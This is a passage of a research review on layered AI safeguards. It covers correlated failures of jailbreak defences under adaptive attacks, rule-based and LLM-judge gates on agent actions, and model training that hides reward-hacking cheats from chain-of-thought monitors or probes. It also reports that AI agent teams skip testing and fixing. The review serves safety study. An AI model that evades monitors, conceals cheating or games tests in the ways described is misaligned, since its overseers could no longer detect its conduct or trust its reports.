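These effects may not be independent, though. People who get past the classifier are likely to be more determined, and may also be good at getting past account checks. The last column of the table shows the results if the checks cut what remains of A after the classifier by only 10%.

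| Portfolio | Cost | Loss left if effects are independent | Loss left if classifier and checks overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Classifier | 2 | 90 | 90 |
| Classifier and sandbox | 4 | 48 | 48 |
| Classifier, checks and monitor | 5 | 42 | 51 |
| Classifier, checks and sandbox | 5 | 36 | 45 |
| Classifier, monitor and sandbox | 6 | 37.2 | 37.2 |

If the effects are independent, the developer should reject the last portfolio, because the one above it costs less and leaves less risk. With the overlap, the last portfolio leaves less risk than the one above it and is the best that 6 units can buy. A small overlap is enough to reverse the choice, since the two portfolios leave equal risk when the checks cut A to 64% of what the classifier leaves, compared with 60% under independence.

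Ranking the measures one at a time would hide the problem. The checks look best on their own, removing 40 units of loss for 1 unit of cost. A developer who buys them first, then keeps adding whichever affordable measure removes the most loss per unit of cost, ends up with the classifier, the checks and the sandbox. With the overlap, this leaves 45 units of loss and one unit of unspent budget, which is too little to buy another measure.

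The monitor and the sandbox could also overlap. If the monitor removes only 10% of what the sandbox leaves of B, the last portfolio leaves 46.2 units, and the one with the checks is slightly better again at 45. Testing each pair of measures on the same cases would therefore help the developer more than slightly improving the estimates of how well each measure works alone.

Four measures give only 16 possible portfolios, few enough to check by hand, but 20 give more than a million, so Mancuso and colleagues wrote an efficient search algorithm. For AI, finding credible estimates is much harder than searching the combinations.

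### Whether the numbers are good enough to use

The main argument for using numbers is that they make assumptions visible. If one expert thinks ten groups attack smaller companies and another thinks forty, they know exactly what they disagree about. If both used a word such as "significant", they might never notice that they disagree. Murray and colleagues add in their methodology paper that numbers are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and reported damage doesn't change, somebody can look for the mistake.

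The objection is that the worst harms are rare or have never happened, so the inputs are largely guesses. American aviation rules require some catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, but AI has no comparable record. Even thirty years without a certain kind of attack would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance of almost 10%. Touzet and colleagues also warn that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise. A reader may remember the $103 million figure but forget the range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion.

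Expected loss also doesn't show how severe a harm could be. Each year, a certain loss of 100 units and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100,000 have the same expected loss, but a company might survive only the first. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a given amount. A developer could first set a limit on that chance, then choose the portfolio with the lowest expected loss among those that meet it.

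When data are lacking, the best approach is to use ranges and look for measures that do well across them. Mancuso named imprecise probabilities as a subject for further work. In the invented example, suppose that the 100 units for scenario A are little more than a guess and that the budget is only 4. If B is 60 units and the measures' effects are independent, the classifier and the sandbox are the best choice for any value of A from about 16 to 350 units. The developer would therefore still choose the right measures if the estimate for A were too high or too low by a factor of three.

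The classifier and the sandbox are in both leading portfolios at a budget of 6, with or without the overlaps, so the developer can buy them immediately. Only the choice between the checks and the monitor depends on how the measures overlap, and the developer can test that before choosing.

Using ranges doesn't make up for a scenario missing from the model. If the developer has left out theft of the weights, better security for the weights doesn't reduce the calculated expected loss, so the method won't select it at any price.

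## Experiments that measure whether stacked safeguards fail together

In the budget example, the better purchase depended on how much the account checks overlap with the classifier. Two experiments measured this kind of overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked seven chatbot safeguards with an adversary that adapted to them. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested rules and AI judges on a fixed set of dangerous actions by AI agents. Yang found that adding a different kind of safeguard helped a lot, while Alotaibi and Ahmed mostly found that it didn't.

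### Three questions about a stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed worked with two open models from 2023, each with about seven billion parameters. Their main target was Vicuna, which gives harmful answers fairly easily, and they repeated the work on Llama 2, which refuses more readily. For each of 100 harmful requests, an automated attack searched for a prompt that would get a harmful answer past the safeguard it faced. The search involves chance, so they ran it three times. These were the safeguards:

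- a likelihood filter, which blocks prompts containing wording that the model finds improbable
- a token-anomaly check, which looks for odd strings of characters without using any AI
- two probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, one at an early stage of its processing and one in the middle
- a guard model, which is a separate AI that classifies requests and replies
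- a refusal prompt, which is a fixed instruction that makes the model more inclined to refuse
- a perturbation vote, which sends the model several slightly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of its responses

The experiment separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

1. Are the same requests vulnerable? The attacker takes on each safeguard separately, with prompts made for that safeguard.
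2. Do two safeguards miss the same input? Both see an identical prompt. The correlation formula for joint misses applies only to this question.
3. What gets through the assembled stack? The attacker faces all the safeguards at once.

Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Suppose an attacker gets a weapons request past a filter with one prompt and gets the same request past a classifier with another. If each safeguard would catch the prompt that beat the other, a stack of the two stops both prompts. A third prompt might still get past both safeguards, and only an attack on the whole stack can test for that. A safeguard can also alter the prompt, so that the next one receives input that nobody tested it on.

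### Seven safeguards against an adaptive attack

The table shows how each safeguard did alone on Vicuna. Attack success is the share of harmful requests for which the attack got a harmful answer. The last column is the share of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered.

| Safeguard | Success of first attack | Success of second attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
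| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly check | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation vote | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

To answer the first question, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a baseline by running the first attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no safeguard. The attack tended to succeed on the same requests each time, with an average φ of 0.62 between runs. The 15 pairs of safeguards that leave out the guard model had φ between 0.49 and 0.65. Five pairs were above 0.62, but by at most 0.026, while the baseline varied by 0.094 between pairs of runs. No pair measurably exceeded the baseline, so these correlations are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

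The safeguards are not independent, since their failures are correlated with a φ of about 0.6. But the experiment can't show that they fail together because of something they have in common. Differences in difficulty between requests explain much of the correlation, since controlling for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the average correlation.

Pairs that included the guard model had φ between 0.01 and 0.11. The guard model let so little through that there were hardly any failures to correlate, so these low values are only weak evidence that the pairs are excellent combinations.

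For the second question, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 finished attack prompts, 100 from each safeguard's search and 100 from the search with no safeguard, and tested every safeguard on all of them. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a φ of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. The token-anomaly check blocked seven and the middle probe 30, so four of the seven safeguards left the model's answers almost unchanged. The guard model blocked 786. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including the unprotected model in such a test, because without that comparison, safeguards that do nothing appear to share weaknesses.

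On Llama 2, by contrast, the middle probe added almost no protection even though it blocked 514 of 800 prompts (64%). Nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway, so almost the same attacks succeeded with the probe as without it.

The third question matters most to a developer. On Vicuna, the full stack let through 2.3% of requests, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone. That difference, seven successes versus nine in 300 attempts, is too small to be meaningful, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the other six safeguards without the guard model. The requests on which the attack had beaten each of the six separately implied that 47% would get through the six together, but 57% did. The best of the six let through 65% alone, so adding the other five reduced that by about seven percentage points instead of the expected 17. They also tested four pairs of safeguards, and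 no pair let through less than its stronger member did alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between safeguards, but chance in the attack could explain much of it. If two runs each succeed on 74% of requests and φ is 0.62, both succeed on only about 67%. That seven-point drop involves no safeguard, and the shortfalls for the four pairs were seven to nine points. Whichever explanation is right, a developer who combines results from separate attacks will be too optimistic.

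The safeguards interacted much more clearly in the false refusals, where no attack was involved. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, 60% of the harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. The assembled stack refused 83%, including 23 requests that no single safeguard had refused. Independent refusals would have given 81%, but the stack came close to that figure by coincidence. The safeguards' individual refusals overlapped a good deal, which lowered the total, while combining the safeguards created new refusals, which raised it. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests from a collection built to test excessive refusal, the stack refused 398.

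The second attack changed the ranking of the safeguards. It tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first, and did worse against every safeguard except the guard model, where its success rate was 19%, up from 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that about 81% of attempts against the guard model still failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard. The refusal prompt, which had done nothing against the first attack, was now the best of the seven. A developer who had tested with only the first attack might have kept the guard model and dropped the refusal prompt. As with the first attack, no pair of safeguards measurably exceeded the baseline.

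The method also stops working when the safeguards, or the model itself, are good. On Llama 2, the first attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests, and the baseline φ ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. After two runs, no pair appeared to exceed the baseline, but a third run moved the baseline so far that the comparison became useless. Joint failures are therefore hardest to measure among the strongest safeguards, where developers most want to know about them.

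### Rules and AI judges for agent actions

Yang studied gates, which are safeguards that check an AI agent's action before it takes effect. The test cases were 1,119 written examples of actions, of which 560 were labeled "block". One gate was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text. The other four were general-purpose language models acting as judges, three of them versions of Claude and one recorded as GPT-5.5. Yang ran every gate on the same actions, so the results answer the second of the three questions. No adversary adapted to the gates.

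Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, they would both have missed about six actions (1.1%), but they both missed 29. The rules missed 13.4%, and the rules and one of those judges both missed seven actions, close to the eight expected if their misses were independent. The φ works out at 0.43 for the two judges and about zero for the rules and the judge.

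Yang turns such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the individual miss rates)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives the number of independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would produce the joint miss rate measured in the test.

- Two judges: the joint miss rate is 29/560, or 5.2%, and the geometric mean is 10.5%. That gives −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.3 layers.
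- Rules and one judge: the joint miss rate is 7/560, or 1.25%. The geometric mean of 13.4% and 10.5% is 11.9%. That gives −4.38 / −2.13, or about 2.1 layers.

The second judge therefore added about a third of a layer, and the rules added a full layer. A result slightly above two means the pair did a little better than independence predicts, but with only seven joint misses, the 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 2.5. Yang also formally tested whether the rules and the judges fail independently. The test found no correlation, which does not establish independence.

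The number measures how independent the layers are, not how well they work. Two independent layers that each miss half of all cases count as 2.0 layers but together let through 25%, while the two judges count as 1.3 and let through 5%. The number also has a floor that depends on the individual miss rates. The floor is 1 for two equally good layers that miss exactly the same cases, but it can be well above 1 if one layer is much worse than the other, even though the weaker layer adds nothing. Yang therefore reports the floor next to each result, and others who use the measure should too.

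A gate could also refer an action to a human instead of allowing or blocking it. The figures above count a referral as a catch. A referral may stop nothing if nobody is there to review it, so Yang repeated the analysis with referrals counted as misses. GPT-5.5 had referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and its miss rate rose from 1.4% to 9.8%. Five conclusions changed, all of them becoming less favorable to the judge that referred the most actions. The main contrast remained, with any two judges worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers and the rules with one judge worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth only about 1.7.

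### Better alone, no better in the stack

Yang also measured marginal contribution directly, by adding a gate to a stack of three judges and counting the dangerous actions it caught that all three had missed. With referrals counted as misses, the rules caught 17 to 28 such actions, depending on which three judges were in the stack, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13.

Adding a pack of cloud computing rules cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. In the stack, the pack caught nothing new, because the judges had already caught almost everything it added. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, still caught two or three that each set of three judges had missed. These results show that a measure's score on its own can be a poor guide to how much it adds to the stack, though one rule pack can't show that better rules are generally wasted.

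One of the three collections of test cases covered areas that the rules weren't written for, such as cloud accounts and software supply chains. The rules missed 46 of its 87 dangerous actions (52.9%), compared with about 6% in each of the other two collections. Those two results make the rules look better than they are, because both collections had helped shape them. The rules came from a system that Yang had presented earlier. One collection was used to tune them, and the project team added rules when cases in the other exposed a gap.

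A set of 558 risky commands from another research team also gave a weaker result. Every gate missed most of the commands. With referrals counted as misses, the rules and a judge still overlapped less than pairs of judges did, but they were no longer almost independent. They came a little under halfway from complete overlap to independence, while pairs of judges stayed much closer to complete overlap.

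### How far an adaptive adversary explains the conflict

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a cheap, simple safeguard is worth adding to an AI one. The clearest evidence that an adaptive adversary explains the difference comes from a comparison within Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, which kept the safeguards and their settings the same and changed only the attack. Their likelihood filter blocked every prompt from an attack prepared in advance and none from the attack that adapted to it. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form and none after the adaptive attack had modified them.

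An attacker who knows Yang's rules could likewise try to write an action that none of them matches. If that always worked, the share of dangerous actions getting past the rules and one judge would rise from 1.25% to 10.5%, the share that gets past the judge alone. It would be higher still if the attacker could also influence the judge.

The rules missed more than half of the unfamiliar actions even when nobody was trying to evade them, so an adversary doesn't explain everything. The safeguards also differ, since most of those in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack depend on the behaviour or internal activity of one small model, while the rules in Yang's stack check only the action. Nobody has yet run the same stack of rules and judges with and without an adaptive adversary, so it is unknown how much of the difference the adversary explains.

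Some of the agreement between the studies is also weaker than it looks. Yang writes that the correlations between judges match the range of 0.30 to 0.75 in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper. Alotaibi and Ahmed have since revised those figures. The figures also came from separate attacks on each safeguard, so they concern the first question, while Yang's correlations concern the second.

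A coverage matrix should therefore keep accidents and adversaries in separate columns. At the invented company, an agent might introduce a flaw into the code by mistake or on purpose. Fixed rules deserve some credit against mistakes if they were written for that kind of code. Yang's results don't justify any credit against an agent that knows the rules and wants to get past them.

### What old models and written cases leave untested

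Alotaibi and Ahmed tested single exchanges with two small models that are now more than three years old. Their probes could detect only what those models represent internally, and the early probe distinguished two sets of harmless text better than it recognised harm. Dung and Mai's matrix suggests that methods based on a model's internals should fail under different conditions from methods that assess its outputs. Results from newer models give some support for this.

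In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, and compared it with two classifiers, separate AI models that read only the text. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from people paid to look for weaknesses, the probe's scores were less correlated with the stronger classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. All three had learned from similar examples, so the difference probably arises because the probe reads internal activity instead of text. Combining the probe with the stronger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

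The people behind those stored exchanges had not been adapting to the probe. Cunningham and colleagues then let testers attack a complete system that combined a probe and a classifier. The testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. An earlier system without a probe had shown five in 569,000 attempts, a rate that would produce about 1.7 in 198,000, so finding one is no evidence that the probe made the system harder to beat. There is better evidence that the new system reduced the safety tax. It needed about one-eighth of the computing and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The 0.05% isn't comparable with the 83% in the other experiment, where the harmless requests were deliberately close to harmful ones, but it does show that layers need not make a service unusable.

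*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) likewise found that probes complement text classifiers, in this case for detecting requests that would help with cyberattacks. It adds that cases unlike the training examples remain difficult for both. Two safeguards that complement each other on familiar attacks could therefore fail together on new ones.

Yang's judges were recent models, so the study's main limitation is its test cases. People or language models wrote them as single actions with a clear label. In the unfamiliar collection, the project kept only cases where a human reviewer agreed with the original label, dropping 31 of 224. Real agents also take actions whose danger is disputed, or that look harmless individually but do damage together. The study also didn't test human reviewers as a safeguard, although many companies rely on them as the last layer.

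Testers may not even know which model is acting as a layer. For one of Yang's judges, a different version from the one requested answered 50 of the 112 batches of cases, and usually only a field in the log showed this. A company that gets its monitor from a model provider could therefore be running a different safeguard from the one it measured.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

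Many safeguards are now language models, such as guard models, monitors, judges and reviewers of other models' code. Yang found that using models from different companies did little to make them fail separately. A judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek overlapped with the Claude and GPT judges about as much as the Claude judges overlapped with each other.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

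Accuracy complicates such comparisons because two good models agree on most questions by being right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore built a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty is unlikely to be the main explanation.

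This is evidence against the idea that better models will automatically make better checks on each other. As models improve, each one misses less, but a larger share of its misses may also get past the model that checks it. The share of all cases that both models miss could still fall. Both studies used mainly multiple-choice questions and models from 2025 or earlier, and neither shows what causes the trend, so they don't establish how strong it is for today's monitors.

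AI judges also tend to give higher marks to models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had AI judges mark answers without access to the correct ones. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate. Across all nine judges, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's got higher marks even after allowing for their accuracy. At the invented company, a reviewer built on a model similar to the coding agent might approve a flaw because it would have made the same mistake.

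Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to label how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average φ between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

With the same average correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points.

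Kohli's formula is meant for panels that decide by majority vote, while Yang's is for stacks in which any one layer can stop an action. For Yang's two judges, Kohli's formula gives 1.4 and Yang's gives 1.3. The difference is small here, but an analyst who compares stacks should use the same formula throughout.

Kohli also found that shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 14% with a finer division of the items. Alotaibi and Ahmed attributed most of their correlation to difficulty, and Yang's estimates for the judges range from 32% to 62%. The percentages describe somewhat different quantities, and the studies also measured difficulty differently. Kohli rated an item as difficult when 100 human annotators disagreed about it. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the attack's success against the unprotected model, and Yang used the errors of the other gates. Cases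 that are hard for people are evidently not always the ones that are hard for language models. A developer who builds a test set from cases that its staff find hard could therefore miss the ones that would defeat all its monitors at once.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) propose judging how independent models are by comparing the form of their writing, rather than relying on company names. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers with a file-compression program. If two models' answers compress much better together than separately, they share many patterns. The researchers then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

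The rate of shared wrong answers beyond chance was 48% lower in the pairs of models with the least similar writing than in the pairs with the most similar writing. How similar their answers were in meaning made almost no difference. The link between similar writing and shared errors is modest after accounting for capability, and even the least similar pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would produce. Tieman and Markou tested the models on answering questions, not as safeguards. A developer could use the method to shortlist candidates for a second monitor, then run each candidate and the existing monitor on the same dangerous cases to measure how often both miss the same one.

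## Experiments on measures that weaken one another

A new safeguard can make existing ones worse, a possibility the analysis so far has excluded by assuming that each safeguard has a fixed miss rate. Under that assumption, adding a safeguard that can block requests never lets more dangerous requests through. In practice, a new safeguard may degrade the signal another relies on, use computing power or staff time that another needs, or lead people and AI agents to check less carefully because somebody else is checking.

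### Training that hides a model's reasoning

Monitors can read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why this can work. For sufficiently hard tasks, a model has to use its written reasoning as working memory, and it often writes down its plans even when it doesn't have to. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the result, so it doesn't directly reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent.

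A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can become less useful if the developer also uses it in training. If the developer penalises the model whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that this kind of training can make the reasoning less informative.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) describe a severe case of this. They trained a small model on programming tasks in which it could cheat by writing code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The training also pressured the model to evade a monitor. They then picked a version that often cheated and concealed it. About 86% of its solutions were cheats, and the monitor flagged only 1.4% of these cheats. It mistakenly flagged 2.9% of the other solutions, so it was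 less likely to flag a solution when the model had cheated.

Anwar and colleagues repaired some of the damage by training the model further, this time rewarding reasoning that made its output easier to predict. They maximised the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), which measures how much the reasoning Z reduces uncertainty about the output O for someone who already knows the prompt X. This training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. After this training, the monitor caught 37% of cheats, and cheats fell to 27% of solutions. Undetected cheats therefore fell from about 85% of all solutions to about 17%. Most of this improvement came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats.

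Reasoning can also become less informative even when nobody trains against a monitor. Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model to reason more briefly, which saves computing. On a set of science questions, the average score for how complete and readable its reasoning was fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their repair recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the savings. But in experiments with a small model, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that allowing longer responses during training lowered monitorability in most subjects. Developers therefore have to measure how a change in training affects monitorability, because they can't infer this from the length of the reasoning.

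### Accidental training on the reasoning

OpenAI has a policy against grading a model's chain of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning, but it has done so by mistake with several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company disclosed this in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026). It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar mistake at Anthropic, where a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected three models.

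Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also reviewed OpenAI's evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI but describes a case that its tests could miss. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected training episodes, and the grader marked it down only in those episodes, the model might learn to stop mentioning it while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of episodes, so this would involve only about 15 episodes in a million. But training includes so many episodes that even this might be enough to teach the model to stop. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed such warning signs.

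Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version. But they think a large improvement in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability. In April 2026, OpenAI released part of its monitorability test suite, which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

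Current models also seem to have little deliberate control over their written reasoning. OpenAI found that this control increases somewhat with a model's size but decreases with further training and longer thinking. Even so, *Monitoring Monitorability* lists several reasons to expect monitorability to decline, including penalties for long reasoning and new designs that don't reason in text.

### Interpretability tools used in training

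A probe, which reads a model's internal activity, creates the same temptation. If a probe can detect harmfulness, a developer may want to train the model until the probe no longer detects it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on models that complied with harmful requests. Training against a fixed probe shifted the models' internal activity to the side that the probe classed as safe but left much of the harmful behaviour. Updating the probe after every training step reduced harmful behaviour substantially. A new probe could still detect harmfulness in the trained models about as well as before.

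An existing monitor may stop working even when a developer could train a new probe that works. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied this at the interpretability company Goodfire in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They gave a model number puzzles and a file containing the answer, which they told it not to open. Ordinary training raised the rate at which it opened the file from about 15% to 100% of attempts. Adding a penalty based on a cheating score computed from the model's internal representations almost eliminated this behaviour.

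The original probe's accuracy depended on how training applied the penalty. When training could directly change the internal activity behind the score, accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. When the score only lowered the reward for an attempt, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. A new probe reached 97% to 98% in every case.

In a second experiment, on harmful answers, after long training through a probe, the original probe tended to rate harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. Regularly updating the probe used in training didn't protect the original. Probes at many other points in the model also lost accuracy, so the developer could not solve the problem by moving the original probe elsewhere. The experiments used small open models, and the second had only one run per setting.

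An interpretability audit that relies on an old probe could pass a model whose misbehaviour the probe no longer detects. Retraining the probe fixes this, but only if the developer has good examples of the misbehaviour and knows that the old probe has failed. A coverage matrix should not count the same probe both as a training method and as an independent check on the result.

### Predicting which defences conflict

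Researchers studied conflicts of this kind in older machine-learning systems, mostly classifiers, before such conflicts became a concern for language models. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys how a defence against one risk changes a model's exposure to others. For example, adversarial training teaches a model to handle inputs altered to fool it. But it also makes it easier to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data, because it widens the difference between how the model treats records it was trained on and how it treats others.

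"SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks" attributes the side effects of defences on other risks to overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely, and memorisation, where it stores individual records. A defence that increases either will tend to increase the risks that depend on it. The paper uses this idea to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and its experiments supported both predictions. A cell in a coverage matrix may therefore need an entry such as "raises the risk", because "nothing" would hide the harm.

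In a later paper, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, tried to predict which defences work together. A simple existing rule says that two defences are compatible if they act at different stages, such as one on the training data and one during training. Their method, Def\Con, also asks two questions:

- Does the later defence protect against something that the earlier one uses?
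- Does the later defence overwrite changes that the earlier one made?

An owner can watermark a model by training it to respond oddly to a few special inputs, to make stolen copies recognisable. Adversarial training can suppress those responses and so remove the watermark, even though the two defences act at different stages.

On eight combinations from earlier research, Def\Con had a balanced accuracy of 90%, compared with 40% for the simple rule. On 30 combinations that the researchers tested themselves, the figures were 86% and 36%. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to compatible and conflicting combinations, so random guessing would score 50%, which is higher than the simple rule scored on either set.

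Def\Con's accuracy may not carry over to language models, but the questions take little effort to answer before running a more demanding test. Answering them would reveal the problem with probes, for example, because training through a probe can overwrite the pattern the probe detects. The questions don't cover conflicts outside the model, such as a capability evaluation that requires a developer to turn off other safeguards.

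### Filtering training data and other safeguards

Measures can also make up for each other's weaknesses. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after removing documents related to dangerous biology. About 91% of documents passed a keyword check and needed no further review, and in one version of the filter a small classifier reviewed some of the rest. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

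They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of further training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material. The two safeguards had different weaknesses:

| Test | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the dangerous topics | resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (pieces of text) | much less resistant |
| Further training on harmless text | kept its effect | quickly lost its effect |
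| Questions supplied with a passage containing the answer | gave little protection | kept the model from using the passage |

Filtering resisted more than ten times as much further training as the earlier safeguards. Models with both safeguards performed best overall across the attacks, but according to O'Brien's summary, none withstood further training combined with supplied information. The models were small, and the tests measured knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to build a weapon.

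A third measure, training the model on false versions of the dangerous facts, made filtering less effective. The researchers thought it might help more than filtering alone, but the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the questions about dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, without teaching them more dangerous facts. Even if that is right, the results gave the developer no reason to add the measure.

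### Competition for computing power, time and data

Safety measures can compete for the same resources even when they don't affect each other technically. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI estimated in August that its new continuous monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors, which makes monitoring about one-sixth of the total. The company also paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

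Staff time can be scarcer than computing. OpenAI's rule is to stop a flagged process if its teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert is false. This is safer than letting the process run until somebody proves it dangerous, but every extra false alarm can interrupt useful work.

If no actions are blocked automatically, adding a monitor can reduce the number of dangerous actions that staff find. Suppose there are ten dangerous actions a day and staff can review 100 alerts a day. One monitor raises 100 alerts, which include nine of the ten dangerous actions. A second monitor also raises 100 alerts and catches nine, but its misses are independent of the first monitor's and its false alarms are different. Together they flag 9.9 of the dangerous actions on average, but they raise about 192 separate alerts. If staff review 100 of these at random, they find only about five dangerous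 actions. If they start with the alerts that both monitors raised, they find about nine, the same number as with one monitor. The second monitor helps only if the company also hires more reviewers or reduces the false alarms.

Deleting user records after a few days protects users' privacy if somebody breaks into the system. But a monitor that looks for suspicious patterns over several weeks needs those records, and will miss slow patterns without them. Keeping only a risk score for each account would be a compromise, although reviewers would then find it harder to tell whether an alarm was justified.

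### People and agents who rely on others to check

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. Each new guard is another person who might help a thief. Guards may also become less careful because they expect their colleagues to act, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

Adding guards can quickly increase the risk from insiders. If each guard has an independent 1% chance of working with thieves, and one corrupt guard is enough to let them in, the chance of having at least one corrupt guard rises from 1% with one guard to about 9.6% with ten. The same applies to AI monitors if each one has credentials that could disable the rest of the system. Sagan's argument shows that more guards need not mean more security, but not how often extra guards reduce it.

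In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents also become less careful in groups. They asked either a single agent or a team to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Each team had a manager, who divided the work, and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five Claude models.

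With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer can't assume that a model that is safe in teams on one task will also be safe in teams on another.

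The researchers used another AI model to read the agents' records. On the sepsis task with Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, or to try to fix the problem when they did notice. This is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. The table shows the sepsis results for all five models. The last column gives the share of each improvement that these three behaviours account for.

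| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team | Share linked to testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
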